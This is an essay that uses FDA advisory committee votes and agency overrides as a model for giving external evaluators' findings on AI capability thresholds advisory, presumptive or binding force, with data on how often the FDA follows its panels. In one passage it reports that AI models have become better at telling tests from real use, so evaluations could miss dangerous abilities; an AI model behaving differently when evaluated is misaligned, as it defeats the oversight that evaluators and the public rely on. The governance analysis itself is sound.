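# FDA advisory committee votes and agency overrides as a model for external rulings on AI capability thresholds

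## Threshold findings and the force they can have

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has said in advance that it will act, for example by adding safeguards or pausing. The best-known thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Developers test new models against these thresholds and usually decide for themselves whether a model has reached one. Outside organisations now test models too, and when they disagree with the developer, someone has to decide whose conclusion counts.

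The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. On difficult applications, it convenes advisory committees, panels of outside experts who examine the evidence and vote on the agency's questions. The FDA is an obvious comparison for external rulings on AI capability thresholds because it has worked for decades with the same division of labour, in which specialists answer a technical question and a body that is free to disagree with them makes the decision.

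### Thresholds, frameworks and promises to pause

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form of the promise: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Karnofsky's example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

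Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, defines its first weapons threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold, for novel weapons, when a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

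A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying a model if a stated condition is met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic made a broad one in its first framework, of September 2023, promising to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now makes a narrower promise to delay when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or when all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments that it cannot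 yet match. It justifies the change by citing a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

### Why a developer's ruling on itself invites doubt

A decision-maker is interested if it gains or loses, financially or competitively, from its own ruling. A developer judging its own model is interested because finding that the model has crossed a threshold means paying for safeguards and perhaps losing weeks to a rival, while the opposite finding has no immediate downside for it.

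The frameworks do little to offset this. Anthropic is at least explicit that its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company will deploy, while outside reviewers comment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that most developers attach phrases like "may consider" to steps as serious as a pause, and that readers often cannot tell who has the final decision or a veto.

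Vague thresholds give companies more room to act in their own interest. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It then revised the threshold's wording in April and again in July, explaining that the idea had proven hard to define. The explanation is plausible, but a company that can rewrite the threshold has an advantage that the subject of an ordinary test does not. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues on broader grounds that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", because the risks fall on everyone.

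None of this proves any particular ruling wrong, and developers do sometimes make rulings that are inconvenient for them. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that its automated-research threshold had been met, nine days before its shares were due to start trading. But it made the declaration in a filing to the US securities regulator, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons it normally lacks to be candid about risk.

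### Measuring, finding and deciding

People who say a model "crossed the threshold" may mean a measurement, a finding or a decision about what follows. The autumn 2026 arguments over Anthropic's models are hard to understand without distinguishing the three.

A measurement produces a number or an observation, such as how many novices completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help. Even this step is unreliable. Karnofsky notes that most tests are much easier than the task that would make a model dangerous. He proposes adding "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

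A threshold finding is an evaluator's conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the evaluator cannot rule out that it has. To reach one, the evaluator has to compare the measurement with the framework's wording. Anthropic's automated-research threshold, for example, can be met in two ways. The one at issue in 2026 requires that the company observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and that automation plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling.

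METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's use of its own AI explained some 80% of the speed-up. The estimate therefore sits almost exactly on the line, with the uncertainty spilling over on both sides. Conclusions spread out accordingly:

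- Anthropic, in its risk report of August 2026, did not believe its models had reached the threshold.
- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the evaluators thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed what they call the early warning threshold.
- Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company had crossed it.
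- Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and told the securities regulator a day later that the company had.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how the statements in the last pair can be consistent, even though they seem to contradict each other. The first was about a single model, while the second was based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Because the policy uses the word "expect", it allows a finding that no test of an existing model could produce.

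A fixed rule can determine the finding from the measurement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one for automated AI research. The rule uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and sets the threshold at five times a baseline rate of improvement. Claude Mythos Preview, whose test results Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, scored 161. The previous model had scored 152 61 days earlier, so the rate of improvement was 53.85 points a year, or 3.29 times the baseline. Measured from an earlier model that scored 145 in November 2025, the ratio is 2.66. Both ratios are below five, so the model does not cross the threshold.

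The finding still depends on judgement, even though the arithmetic is indisputable. Choosing five as the threshold was a judgement, and a threshold of two would have produced the opposite finding from the same numbers. The scores also involved judgement, because Anthropic had calculated them from its own selection of benchmarks.

The developer decides separately how to respond to a finding that a model has crossed a threshold. METR thought that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A crossing also doesn't automatically lead to a pause. For automated research, Anthropic's stated plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, and it reserves delay for the two competitive situations above. An outsider's finding, even one that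 nobody may contest, can therefore have no more force than the consequence that the framework attaches to it.

### Advisory, presumptive and binding findings

An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews the developer's risk assessment. One example is METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though the companies do supply access and computing credit, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator whose staff work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this arrangement for a METR team in October 2026.

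A decision overrides an expert body when it departs from the body's finding or recommendation on the question the body had to answer. How hard it is to override a finding depends on the force the finding has.

- An **advisory finding** is one that the decision-maker may reject without any legal or contractual consequence. Bad publicity may follow, but no breach.
- A **presumptive finding** takes effect unless the decision-maker overrides it by a set procedure and for stated reasons.
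- A **binding finding** is one that the decision-maker must carry out and cannot set aside on its own authority. A court or an arbitrator may still be able to.

A duty to explain is a legal or contractual obligation to give reasons for an override. It does not by itself make a finding presumptive, because an agency may have to give the public its reasons even though its decision takes effect immediately, whatever the experts found. Comply or explain is a related rule from company governance that applies to the standing provisions of a code. The organisation must follow each provision or publish its reasons for not doing so.

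A hypothetical case shows how the three kinds of finding differ. A developer plans to launch a model on 1 July. Under its framework, it may sell a model past the biological-weapons threshold only with stronger filters on dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. On 1 June an external evaluator reports that the model is past that threshold. In the evaluator's trial, volunteers without laboratory experience used the model to complete a harmless procedure that a control group could not finish. The developer's biologists accept the results but reject the conclusion. They point out that the volunteers had a well-stocked laboratory and an instructor nearby, which a real novice would not have.

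| Force of the finding | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Nobody | No deadline | The model launches on 1 July with ordinary safeguards |
| Presumptive | The developer's board, if it wants to override | 21 June, under the procedure agreed beforehand | The finding takes effect and the launch waits for the stronger safeguards |
| Binding | The developer, by installing the stronger safeguards | Before any launch | The model stays off the market; launching it anyway is a breach |

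Under the advisory rule, the biologists never have to persuade anyone outside the company that their objection is sound. The developer loses no time if they are right, but the model also goes on sale if they are wrong. In that case, the evaluator can publish its disagreement if its contract allows.

The presumptive rule puts the burden on the party that wants to launch. The board must sign a document that answers the evaluator's evidence, in this case by showing why an instructor in the room spoils the trial. Simply stating that the company disagrees is not enough. A board that first meets on 25 June is too late, so delay works against the launch under this rule, whereas it would have favoured the launch under the advisory rule.

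If the finding is binding, the biologists may still disagree with it, but their colleagues must install the filters. The developer can ask the evaluator to repeat the trial without the instructor, or appeal to an outside body if a contract or statute names one, but the model stays unreleased in the meantime. This requires someone with the standing and the will to enforce the obligation, without whom a formally binding finding is advisory in practice.

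In this case the finding comes before the launch, which real findings often don't. METR's November review, for example, concerned models that Anthropic already had in July. Blocking the launch doesn't help when a model is already in use, so the rule needs a date by which the developer must add the safeguards or withdraw the model.

### Overrides towards caution and towards risk

If the developer in the hypothetical case launches without the stronger safeguards, it overrides the evaluator in the direction of risk. If the evaluator had instead found that the model was below the threshold, and the developer had installed the safeguards anyway, that would be an override in the direction of caution. The FDA overrode its panel in the direction of risk in 2021, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the panel's advice.

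There is a good case for treating overrides towards caution differently from overrides towards risk. A mistaken override towards caution wastes money and time, and keeps a useful product from people who would have benefited. With biological weapons, the harm from a mistaken override towards risk may be impossible to undo. Anthropic's framework already allows overrides towards caution, since nothing in its commitments stops the company from holding back a model it has no obligation to hold back. An outside finding could work the same way, with a demanding procedure for overrides towards risk and none for overrides towards caution.

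The labels, however, describe what happens to the model in question, not the total danger in the world. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company alone might leave everyone worse off if less careful rivals move ahead. That may be true in a given case, but any developer could raise the same argument against almost any unwelcome finding.

A finding of "cannot rule out" is hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Those companies acted as if the threshold had been crossed. If a framework doesn't specify whether such a finding counts as a crossing, a developer can receive the same finding, launch with ordinary safeguards, and maintain that it has not overridden anyone.

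## How an FDA advisory committee reaches a vote and what the vote does

Each of the FDA's standing advisory committees for drugs covers a class of medicines and meets in public. A committee's vote is only advisory. The agency controls most of the steps leading up to the vote, and those steps affect how informative it is.

### Convening a panel and choosing its members

The FDA usually decides whether to seek a committee's advice. Under Part 14 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the Commissioner, who heads the agency, may send any prescription drug under review to an advisory committee. Priority goes to drugs that could be a real advance, pose serious safety hazards, have attracted major controversy or have closely balanced benefits and risks. A committee or a member of the public can ask for a hearing, but the Commissioner may refuse.

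Congress has added one constraint, in section 355(s) of title 21 of the U.S. Code (2020). Before the FDA approves a drug whose active ingredient it has never approved, it must either refer the drug to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so in the letter announcing its decision. The rule doesn't apply when the agency rejects a drug.

Section 355(n) governs who sits on the panels. Each panel must have members who are qualified to judge the safety and effectiveness of drugs and who come from a range of disciplines, including at least two with expertise in the disease. It must also have a consumer representative and a representative of drug manufacturers not directly affected by the matter. The FDA's full-time staff cannot vote, and under Part 14 the industry representative ordinarily doesn't either. The Commissioner can remove a member for good cause, which includes demonstrated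 bias.

Specialists in a disease have often worked for the companies that develop drugs for it, so the FDA screens committee members for conflicts of interest. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on expert panels across the US government, has no conflict rules of its own (Administrative Conference of the United States, *Federal Advisory Committee Act*). The FDA instead treats voting members as temporary government employees, who are subject to section 208 of the federal criminal code. That section bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial stake.

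The FDA can waive the conflict-of-interest bar for someone whose expertise it needs. In 2007 it proposed that all members publicly disclose the interests for which they had received waivers, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*. The FDA's current list, *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*, includes a 2014 guidance on publishing waivers and a 2016 guidance on "appearance issues", which are ties that may be lawful but could still make an observer doubt a member's impartiality.

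Screening members for conflicts of interest is easier than finding members who know the disease. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* quotes an agency insider who described a cancer panel in May 2025 as "absolute chaos", partly because a hiring freeze had stopped the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise. Each member's vote counts equally, however well that member knows the disease. On 30 September 2026, the FDA announced a nationwide drive to recruit more members (FDA, 2026).

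### Questions, briefing documents and the hearing

The FDA writes the questions put to the panel. eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*, as in force in August 2026, requires an agency employee, the designated federal officer, to approve the agenda and attend the meeting. The panel has limited room to change a question. The chair can propose another, but according to FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the chair should first check with FDA officials that it fits the announced topic and won't undermine the screening for conflicts of interest. A member with no stake in the original question may have one in the new question.

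Under the same guidance, a voting question should have few qualifiers, not be leading, and avoid double or triple negatives. Officials should answer queries about its meaning before the vote begins, so that all members vote on the same thing.

Members receive briefing documents before the meeting, ideally with the voting questions included. The public gets the written material at the same time, apart from trade secrets and other protected information. The FDA can ask the company for a summary of its data, due at least three weeks before the meeting. Members may request anything else the agency has that they need to make an independent judgement, including the raw data behind a summary. However, in March 2026 an FDA official complained that too many members arrive unprepared (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*).

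The FDA must normally announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead. At the meeting, the company presents its case and the agency explains its concerns, which outsiders might otherwise not hear about while an application is pending. *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency* (McCaughan, 2026) lists this disclosure among the benefits of holding panels.

Part 14 also reserves at least an hour for the public, unless the speakers finish sooner. Anyone who has signed up can speak, and only the chair and other members may question them. The rules of evidence do not apply. The members then discuss the application among themselves. This discussion is open to the public but may be closed where the law permits, for example to protect trade secrets.

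### The vote

FDA panels used to vote in turn, with each member commenting and voting after hearing the earlier votes. Susan Wood described this practice on the public-health blog *The Pump Handle* when the FDA proposed to end it. The agency worried that early votes would influence later ones. An unsure member who has just heard six colleagues vote no may take those votes as evidence, or may not want to stand out in front of a room full of patients and investors. A 6–0 count can then become 9–0 even though the last three members had doubts. Comments made partway through could also change how later voters understood the question.

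In its 2008 guidance, the FDA recommends that committee members vote simultaneously, by raising hands, holding up cards or filling in written ballots. Nobody may discuss the question's meaning during the vote. Someone then reads each member's name and vote aloud for the public record. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wants to know which expert holds each opinion.

Members may explain their votes after voting. If the explanations show that they understood the question differently, the chair or the designated federal officer can reword it and hold a second vote. A simple majority of the voting members present decides the matter, and any member may file a separate report with minority views.

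Simultaneous voting prevents members from being influenced by earlier votes, but a confident early speaker can still sway them during the discussion beforehand. Despite this risk, the guidance encourages a thorough discussion before the vote, so that members hear any objection while it can still change their minds.

### How the wording changes what a vote means

In April 2026 the FDA's cancer panel considered camizestrant, an AstraZeneca drug for a form of advanced breast cancer. Doctors usually change a patient's treatment when the cancer progresses. In AstraZeneca's trial, patients switched to camizestrant earlier, when a test detected a particular mutation. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the panel voted 6–3 against approval. But the FDA had asked the panel whether the drug had shown a clinically meaningful benefit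 when patients switched to it before their cancer progressed.

The two questions are easy to confuse, and the same people can reach different results on each. Suppose nine members consider a cancer drug that delays tumour growth, but nobody yet knows whether it lengthens lives.

| Members | "Did the trial show a clinically meaningful benefit?" | "Should the FDA approve the drug on this evidence?" |
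|---|---|---|
| Four who think the delay is worth having in itself | Yes | Yes |
| Two who agree, but want survival data before the drug goes on sale | Yes | No |
| Three who think a delay matters only if patients live longer | No | No |
| **Result** | **6–3 in favour** | **5–4 against** |

If the FDA approves this drug, it appears to have followed its panel if it asked the first question but has overridden the panel if it asked the second, even though every member holds the same view in both cases. A rejection after the first question is harder to classify, because the agency could accept that the benefit is real and still refuse the drug as too dangerous, which would not contradict the panel's answer.

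Members can also vote on a question other than the one they were asked. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended the camizestrant meeting without a vote, told McKenzie that the panel became "really fixated" on the lack of a survival benefit. Both the FDA and AstraZeneca had said at the start that the trial was not designed to detect a statistically significant survival benefit. Some of the six members who voted against may therefore have thought the benefit was too small, and others that the trial had measured the wrong thing, but the vote count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

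An AI evaluator faces the same problem. If a developer asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, the answer is a threshold finding. But if the developer asks whether to release the model, a "no" might be based on the help it gives novices, on weak security or on general unease about the company. Both sides would then struggle to show whether the developer had answered the evaluator's objection.

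### What the law requires after a vote

In the Federal Advisory Committee Act, Congress found that advisory committees should be "advisory only" and that the responsible official or agency should decide the matters before them. Title 5, §1008 of the U.S. Code makes this the rule unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Congress could therefore give a drug panel binding power, but in title 21, §355(n), it set the panels up to provide advice and recommendations.

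The FDA's regulation gives the Commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee has considered. FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* had the same wording in January 2025. The person holding that discretion can change quickly. In December, the government named Sara Brenner to lead the agency, making her the third person to do so that year (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

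Section 355(n)(7) requires the responsible FDA official, within 90 days of a panel's recommendations, to review them and tell the affected parties either the final decision or why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the decision and its rationale.

An official who rejects the panel's advice must produce the same document as one who follows it. The document must give the reasons for the decision but need not say why the panel was wrong, so this requirement falls short of a duty to explain an override.

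The publication rules in section 355(l) have a similar gap. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must release a package of its review documents within 30 days. The package must summarize disagreements with the company and within the review team, and explain how the agency resolved them and why any official did not agree with the reviewers' conclusions. No provision requires the package to cover disagreements between the FDA and its panel.

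Part 14 requires the committee's written report to state the basis of its advice, but it doesn't require the Commissioner to reply. Someone who believes that the agency broke the committee rules can petition it, but rejecting a vote doesn't break them. The 1972 Act makes the President responsible for a report on the response to recommendations, but only for committees that advise the President, according to the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

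No rule in these texts specifically requires the FDA to explain why it departed from a vote. Oddly, the agency must give reasons if it approves a new drug without consulting a panel, but if it consults one and then does the opposite, it only has to produce the documentation that every decision requires. A court reviewing the approval could still ask whether the FDA had dealt reasonably with important contrary evidence, which might include the panel's arguments. But that review falls under general administrative law and happens only if someone with the right to sue does so.

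The FDA can choose to explain an override. Its 2008 guidance states that the agency seriously considers both the discussion and the votes, but the guidance creates no enforceable duties.

### Whether panels should vote at all

Robert Califf, the FDA Commissioner in 2024, suggested in several interviews that votes can be useful but that not every meeting needs one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, saw this as a threat to voting. The group interviewed 30 current and former committee members between January and July 2024 for *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, and 87% of them gave voting the highest score for importance. The paper also cites a survey by the firm 3D Communications of more than 400 current and former members, 95% of whom wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of medical products.

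These figures show that members value their votes, which is unsurprising because the vote is their most visible influence. They don't show that votes lead to better decisions. The disagreement is also narrower than the Federation implies. Someone can want a vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks and still agree with Califf that a meeting about trial design doesn't need one. The 2008 guidance notes that panels typically don't vote at such meetings, but it doesn't recommend when panels should vote.

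The better argument for voting is that a vote is hard to misrepresent. An agency that wants to approve a drug can probably find a few encouraging remarks in six hours of discussion and present them as the panel's view, but it can't do that with a recorded 8–1 vote against approval. Because every member has answered the same question, the public can also see when the agency departs from the advice, even if nobody has to explain why.

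However, a vote count doesn't show the members' reasons, which are often what the agency needs most. Singh agreed that camizestrant should go to a panel, but she thought the meeting could have been a "more conceptual discussion" of how to test early treatment switching. That might have told the FDA and the company what evidence to collect next. A count also doesn't show how good the evidence was. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported that a panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides in July 2026, although substantive evidence for their benefits and safety was lacking. Anyone who saw only the result would take it for ordinary scientific support.

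Discussion also has weaknesses if the agency can freely choose who takes part. Under Part 14, an ad hoc group that meets to discuss a matter of current interest isn't an advisory committee if it has no continuing role and does little special preparation, so the rules on balanced membership and public hearings don't apply to it. In the summer of 2025 the FDA tried "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause, and BioSpace reports that medical experts criticised them as one-sided.

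Some officials have wanted to go further than dropping votes. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he was considering ending panels on individual drugs, though he later appeared to back away from the idea. Panels were still voting in summer 2026, including on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

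The Federation's proposals are modest. It wants the FDA to keep holding committee votes, specify in its guidance when a vote should take place, and end sequential voting, which the agency has advised against since 2008 but never forbidden. Specifying when to vote would make it harder for the agency to skip a vote it expected to lose, though the FDA would still write the question the committee votes on.

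## How often the FDA convenes its panels and follows them

Since about 2010, the FDA has followed its drug panels' recommendations in more than four out of five cases. It has also consulted them less and less often, and by 2021 it was approving nearly all new drugs without a panel. The high rate of agreement may show, as people who cite it argue, that advice without legal force can still carry weight, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers counted, how much agreement chance alone would produce, and who chose the cases.

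### What the studies counted

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which a panel voted. They included all the FDA's committees, including those for medical devices. They reduced each meeting to one yes-or-no question and found that the agency followed the panel's answer within a year in 78% of cases. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 271 of the meetings concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses for existing ones, and 27 concerned safety measures such as a stronger warning or a withdrawal.

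The larger study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), covers only drugs. The researchers collected the minutes of all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They excluded meetings without a relevant vote, tied votes, votes that a later panel replaced and a few cases they could not classify. For the remaining 298 votes, they compared the majority's recommendation with the FDA's position on 30 November 2022, one to almost thirteen years after the meeting. The two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. If a panel voted on several questions at one meeting, the researchers coded the vote as positive if any answer was favourable.

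The gap between 78% and 88% probably has more to do with the years and products in each sample, and with how each team coded safety votes, than with the longer follow-up. When Daval and colleagues also checked the votes on new drugs after exactly one year, the rate was still 86%. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA had not followed 13 of 27 safety votes within a year, whereas Daval and colleagues, who set no such deadline, found that it had departed from only 3 of 26.

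A third count supports a figure in the mid-80s for drugs. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that the FDA followed the panel within 12 months after 85% of 88 drug meetings, even with three tied votes counted as disagreements. The rate may have risen over time. An older study, which Daval and colleagues cite, found that the FDA departed from 28% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006. According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, the firm 3D Communications also found more agreement after 2015 than before.

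### Which way the FDA departs

In Zhang and colleagues' sample, the FDA departed from its panels 83 times and was stricter than the panel in 62 of those cases. People who claim that the agency is more cautious than its advisers usually cite this result. Breaking down Brennan's figures by type of decision complicates that claim.

| Subject of the vote | FDA stricter than the panel | FDA more lenient than the panel |
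|---|---|---|
| New products | 48 | 8 |
| New uses for existing products | 13 | 1 |
| Safety measures | 1 | 12 |

The FDA was far more cautious than its panels on approvals. It was less cautious than they were on products already on sale, because in 12 cases the panel wanted a warning or some other restriction that the agency had not imposed a year later. When the FDA disagreed with a panel, it usually left things as they were, so new drugs stayed off the market while existing ones stayed on sale. An AI developer with the same habit would be slow to add safeguards to a model it had already released.

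The one-year deadline exaggerates this inertia because late approvals count as disagreement. The FDA eventually approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back after a favourable vote.

In Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA looks stricter than its panels one year after the vote but more permissive after several years. At one year, it had approved 127 of the 149 new drugs that panels had supported and 8 of the 66 they had opposed. That makes 22 departures towards caution and 8 towards risk, nearly the same proportions as in the older study. By November 2022, leaving out the votes that later panels had replaced, the agency had approved 142 of 147 supported drugs and 20 of 60 opposed ones, or 5 departures towards caution and 20 towards risk.

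FDA approvals are usually final, but refusals rarely are, because a company can run another trial and apply again. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median time from panel vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for new evidence to arrive. An approval based on new evidence isn't usefully described as an override, because the panel never gave an opinion on that evidence.

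Panels voted that the FDA should wait for trial results before deciding on three cancer drugs. The agency waited before approving pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, but that approval still counts as a departure from a negative vote if the tally includes approvals made any time after the vote. It approved selinexor and olaparib before the results were in, against the panels' advice.

A one-year deadline removes most of the late approvals, but a favourable vote is still counted as ignored if the FDA refuses the drug for reasons it never put to the panel, such as manufacturing problems. Neither deadline isolates true overrides. To identify them, someone would have to read each decision and check whether the FDA rejected the panel's answer based on the evidence the panel had seen.

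Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from a panel's advice more often when the panel was divided. They found no association between departures and members' conflicts of interest, statements by public speakers or press coverage. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reports that they also found no association with how badly patients needed the drug. The study included only 83 departures, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

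### How much agreement chance would produce

A panel and an agency that both favour most drugs will often agree even if neither pays attention to the other. Suppose each favours 75% of drugs and their choices are independent. Both say yes in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of cases and both say no in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time.

In the 207 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues followed to November 2022, panels favoured approval in 147 (71.0%) and the FDA approved the drug in 162 (78.3%). If the FDA's decisions had been unrelated to the votes, the two would have agreed in 61.9% of cases (0.710 × 0.783 + 0.290 × 0.217), but they agreed in 87.9%.

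Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (87.9 − 61.9) ÷ (100 − 61.9), or 0.68. The table shows the same calculation for the one-year results and for votes on new uses of existing drugs.

| Votes in Daval and colleagues | Panel in favour | FDA approved | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
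|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, after one year (215) | 69% | 63% | 55% | 86% | 0.69 |
| New drugs, by November 2022 (207) | 71% | 78% | 62% | 88% | 0.68 |
| New uses, by November 2022 (57) | 63% | 63% | 53% | 89% | 0.77 |

The link between votes and decisions is fairly strong, though the 88% agreement rate makes it look stronger than it is. A panel that approved every drug would have agreed with the FDA's eventual decision on 162 of the 207 new drugs, or 78%, which is only about ten percentage points below the real panels' rate.

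### Agreement without influence

Agreement above chance doesn't show that the panel changed the FDA's decisions. The panel and the agency look at the same trials, and the agency's reviewers write much of what the panel reads. Both will say yes to a drug that clearly works. The two would agree far more often than chance predicts even if the FDA ignored every vote.

Daval and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA may agree with its advisers for several reasons. The agency may often find them convincing, but they may also be good at predicting what it was going to do anyway, or it may organise the meeting to favour the result it wants. The FDA has some means of influencing the result, since about half the people voting at a typical drug meeting are temporary members who join for that meeting. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the FDA's action matched the majority of temporary members in 87.5%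 of meetings and the majority of permanent members in 80.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison provides no evidence that the FDA packs its panels with favourable members, though it would not detect occasional packing.

A better test of influence is to compare the FDA's position before the vote with its decision afterwards. The briefing documents show what the agency's reviewers thought before the panel met. Most cases are uninformative. In June 2026, a panel voted 9–0 for Moderna's flu vaccine in adults aged 50 to 64, but FDA reviewers had already written that the data met all the success criteria set in advance, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*. An approval would therefore count as agreement without showing whether the panel had any influence.

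Replimune's melanoma treatment RP1 is a more informative case. The FDA had refused it twice, and in briefing documents for a July 2026 panel, agency reviewers called the main trial's data "not interpretable". The panel still voted 10–3 in favour, and the agency approved the treatment a week later (BioSpace, *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*). Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, also reports that the panel supported the treatment and disputed the FDA scientists' arguments.

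Here the panel may well have changed the FDA's decision. But the agency's leadership had also changed that spring, and the new leaders were already reversing their predecessors' decisions on treatments for rare diseases, as BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* describes. They may have wanted to approve RP1 and welcomed a vote that let them overrule their own reviewers. In that case the vote still mattered, because it helped them justify a decision they already favored.

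A vote can also have an effect when the FDA departs from it. After the 6–3 vote against camizestrant in April 2026, the agency asked AstraZeneca for more analyses and postponed its decision so it could study them, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. It then approved the drug. In a count of how often the FDA follows its panels, this case appears as a vote the agency ignored, even though the company probably had to produce more evidence because of it.

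### The power not to ask

All these rates leave out the drugs that never went to a panel. In a 2022 study, Daval and colleagues identified 482 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2010 to 2021. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that only 114 of them, or 24%, had gone to a panel first. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the yearly share fell from 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011 to 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

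Panels had voted for 104 of the 114 drugs and against 10, including eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2016 and aducanumab in 2021. The sample contains only drugs that the FDA approved, so the 91% with panel support is not the rate at which the agency agreed with its panels. It excludes any drug that a panel opposed and the agency refused. The ten also include flibanserin, which is not a clear override because, according to the team's 2023 account, a panel first opposed it and then supported it at a second meeting.

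The reasons the FDA now convenes fewer panels are less clear. The 2023 study suggests that panels take a lot of time and effort, that the agency may rely more on its own reviewers, and that the pandemic disrupted its work. The pandemic can't be the main cause, since the agency could hold meetings online and the number of panels had already peaked in 2012. Craven reports that the FDA's reasons for skipping a panel tend to be broad and that the researchers questioned whether the agency has any stable criteria.

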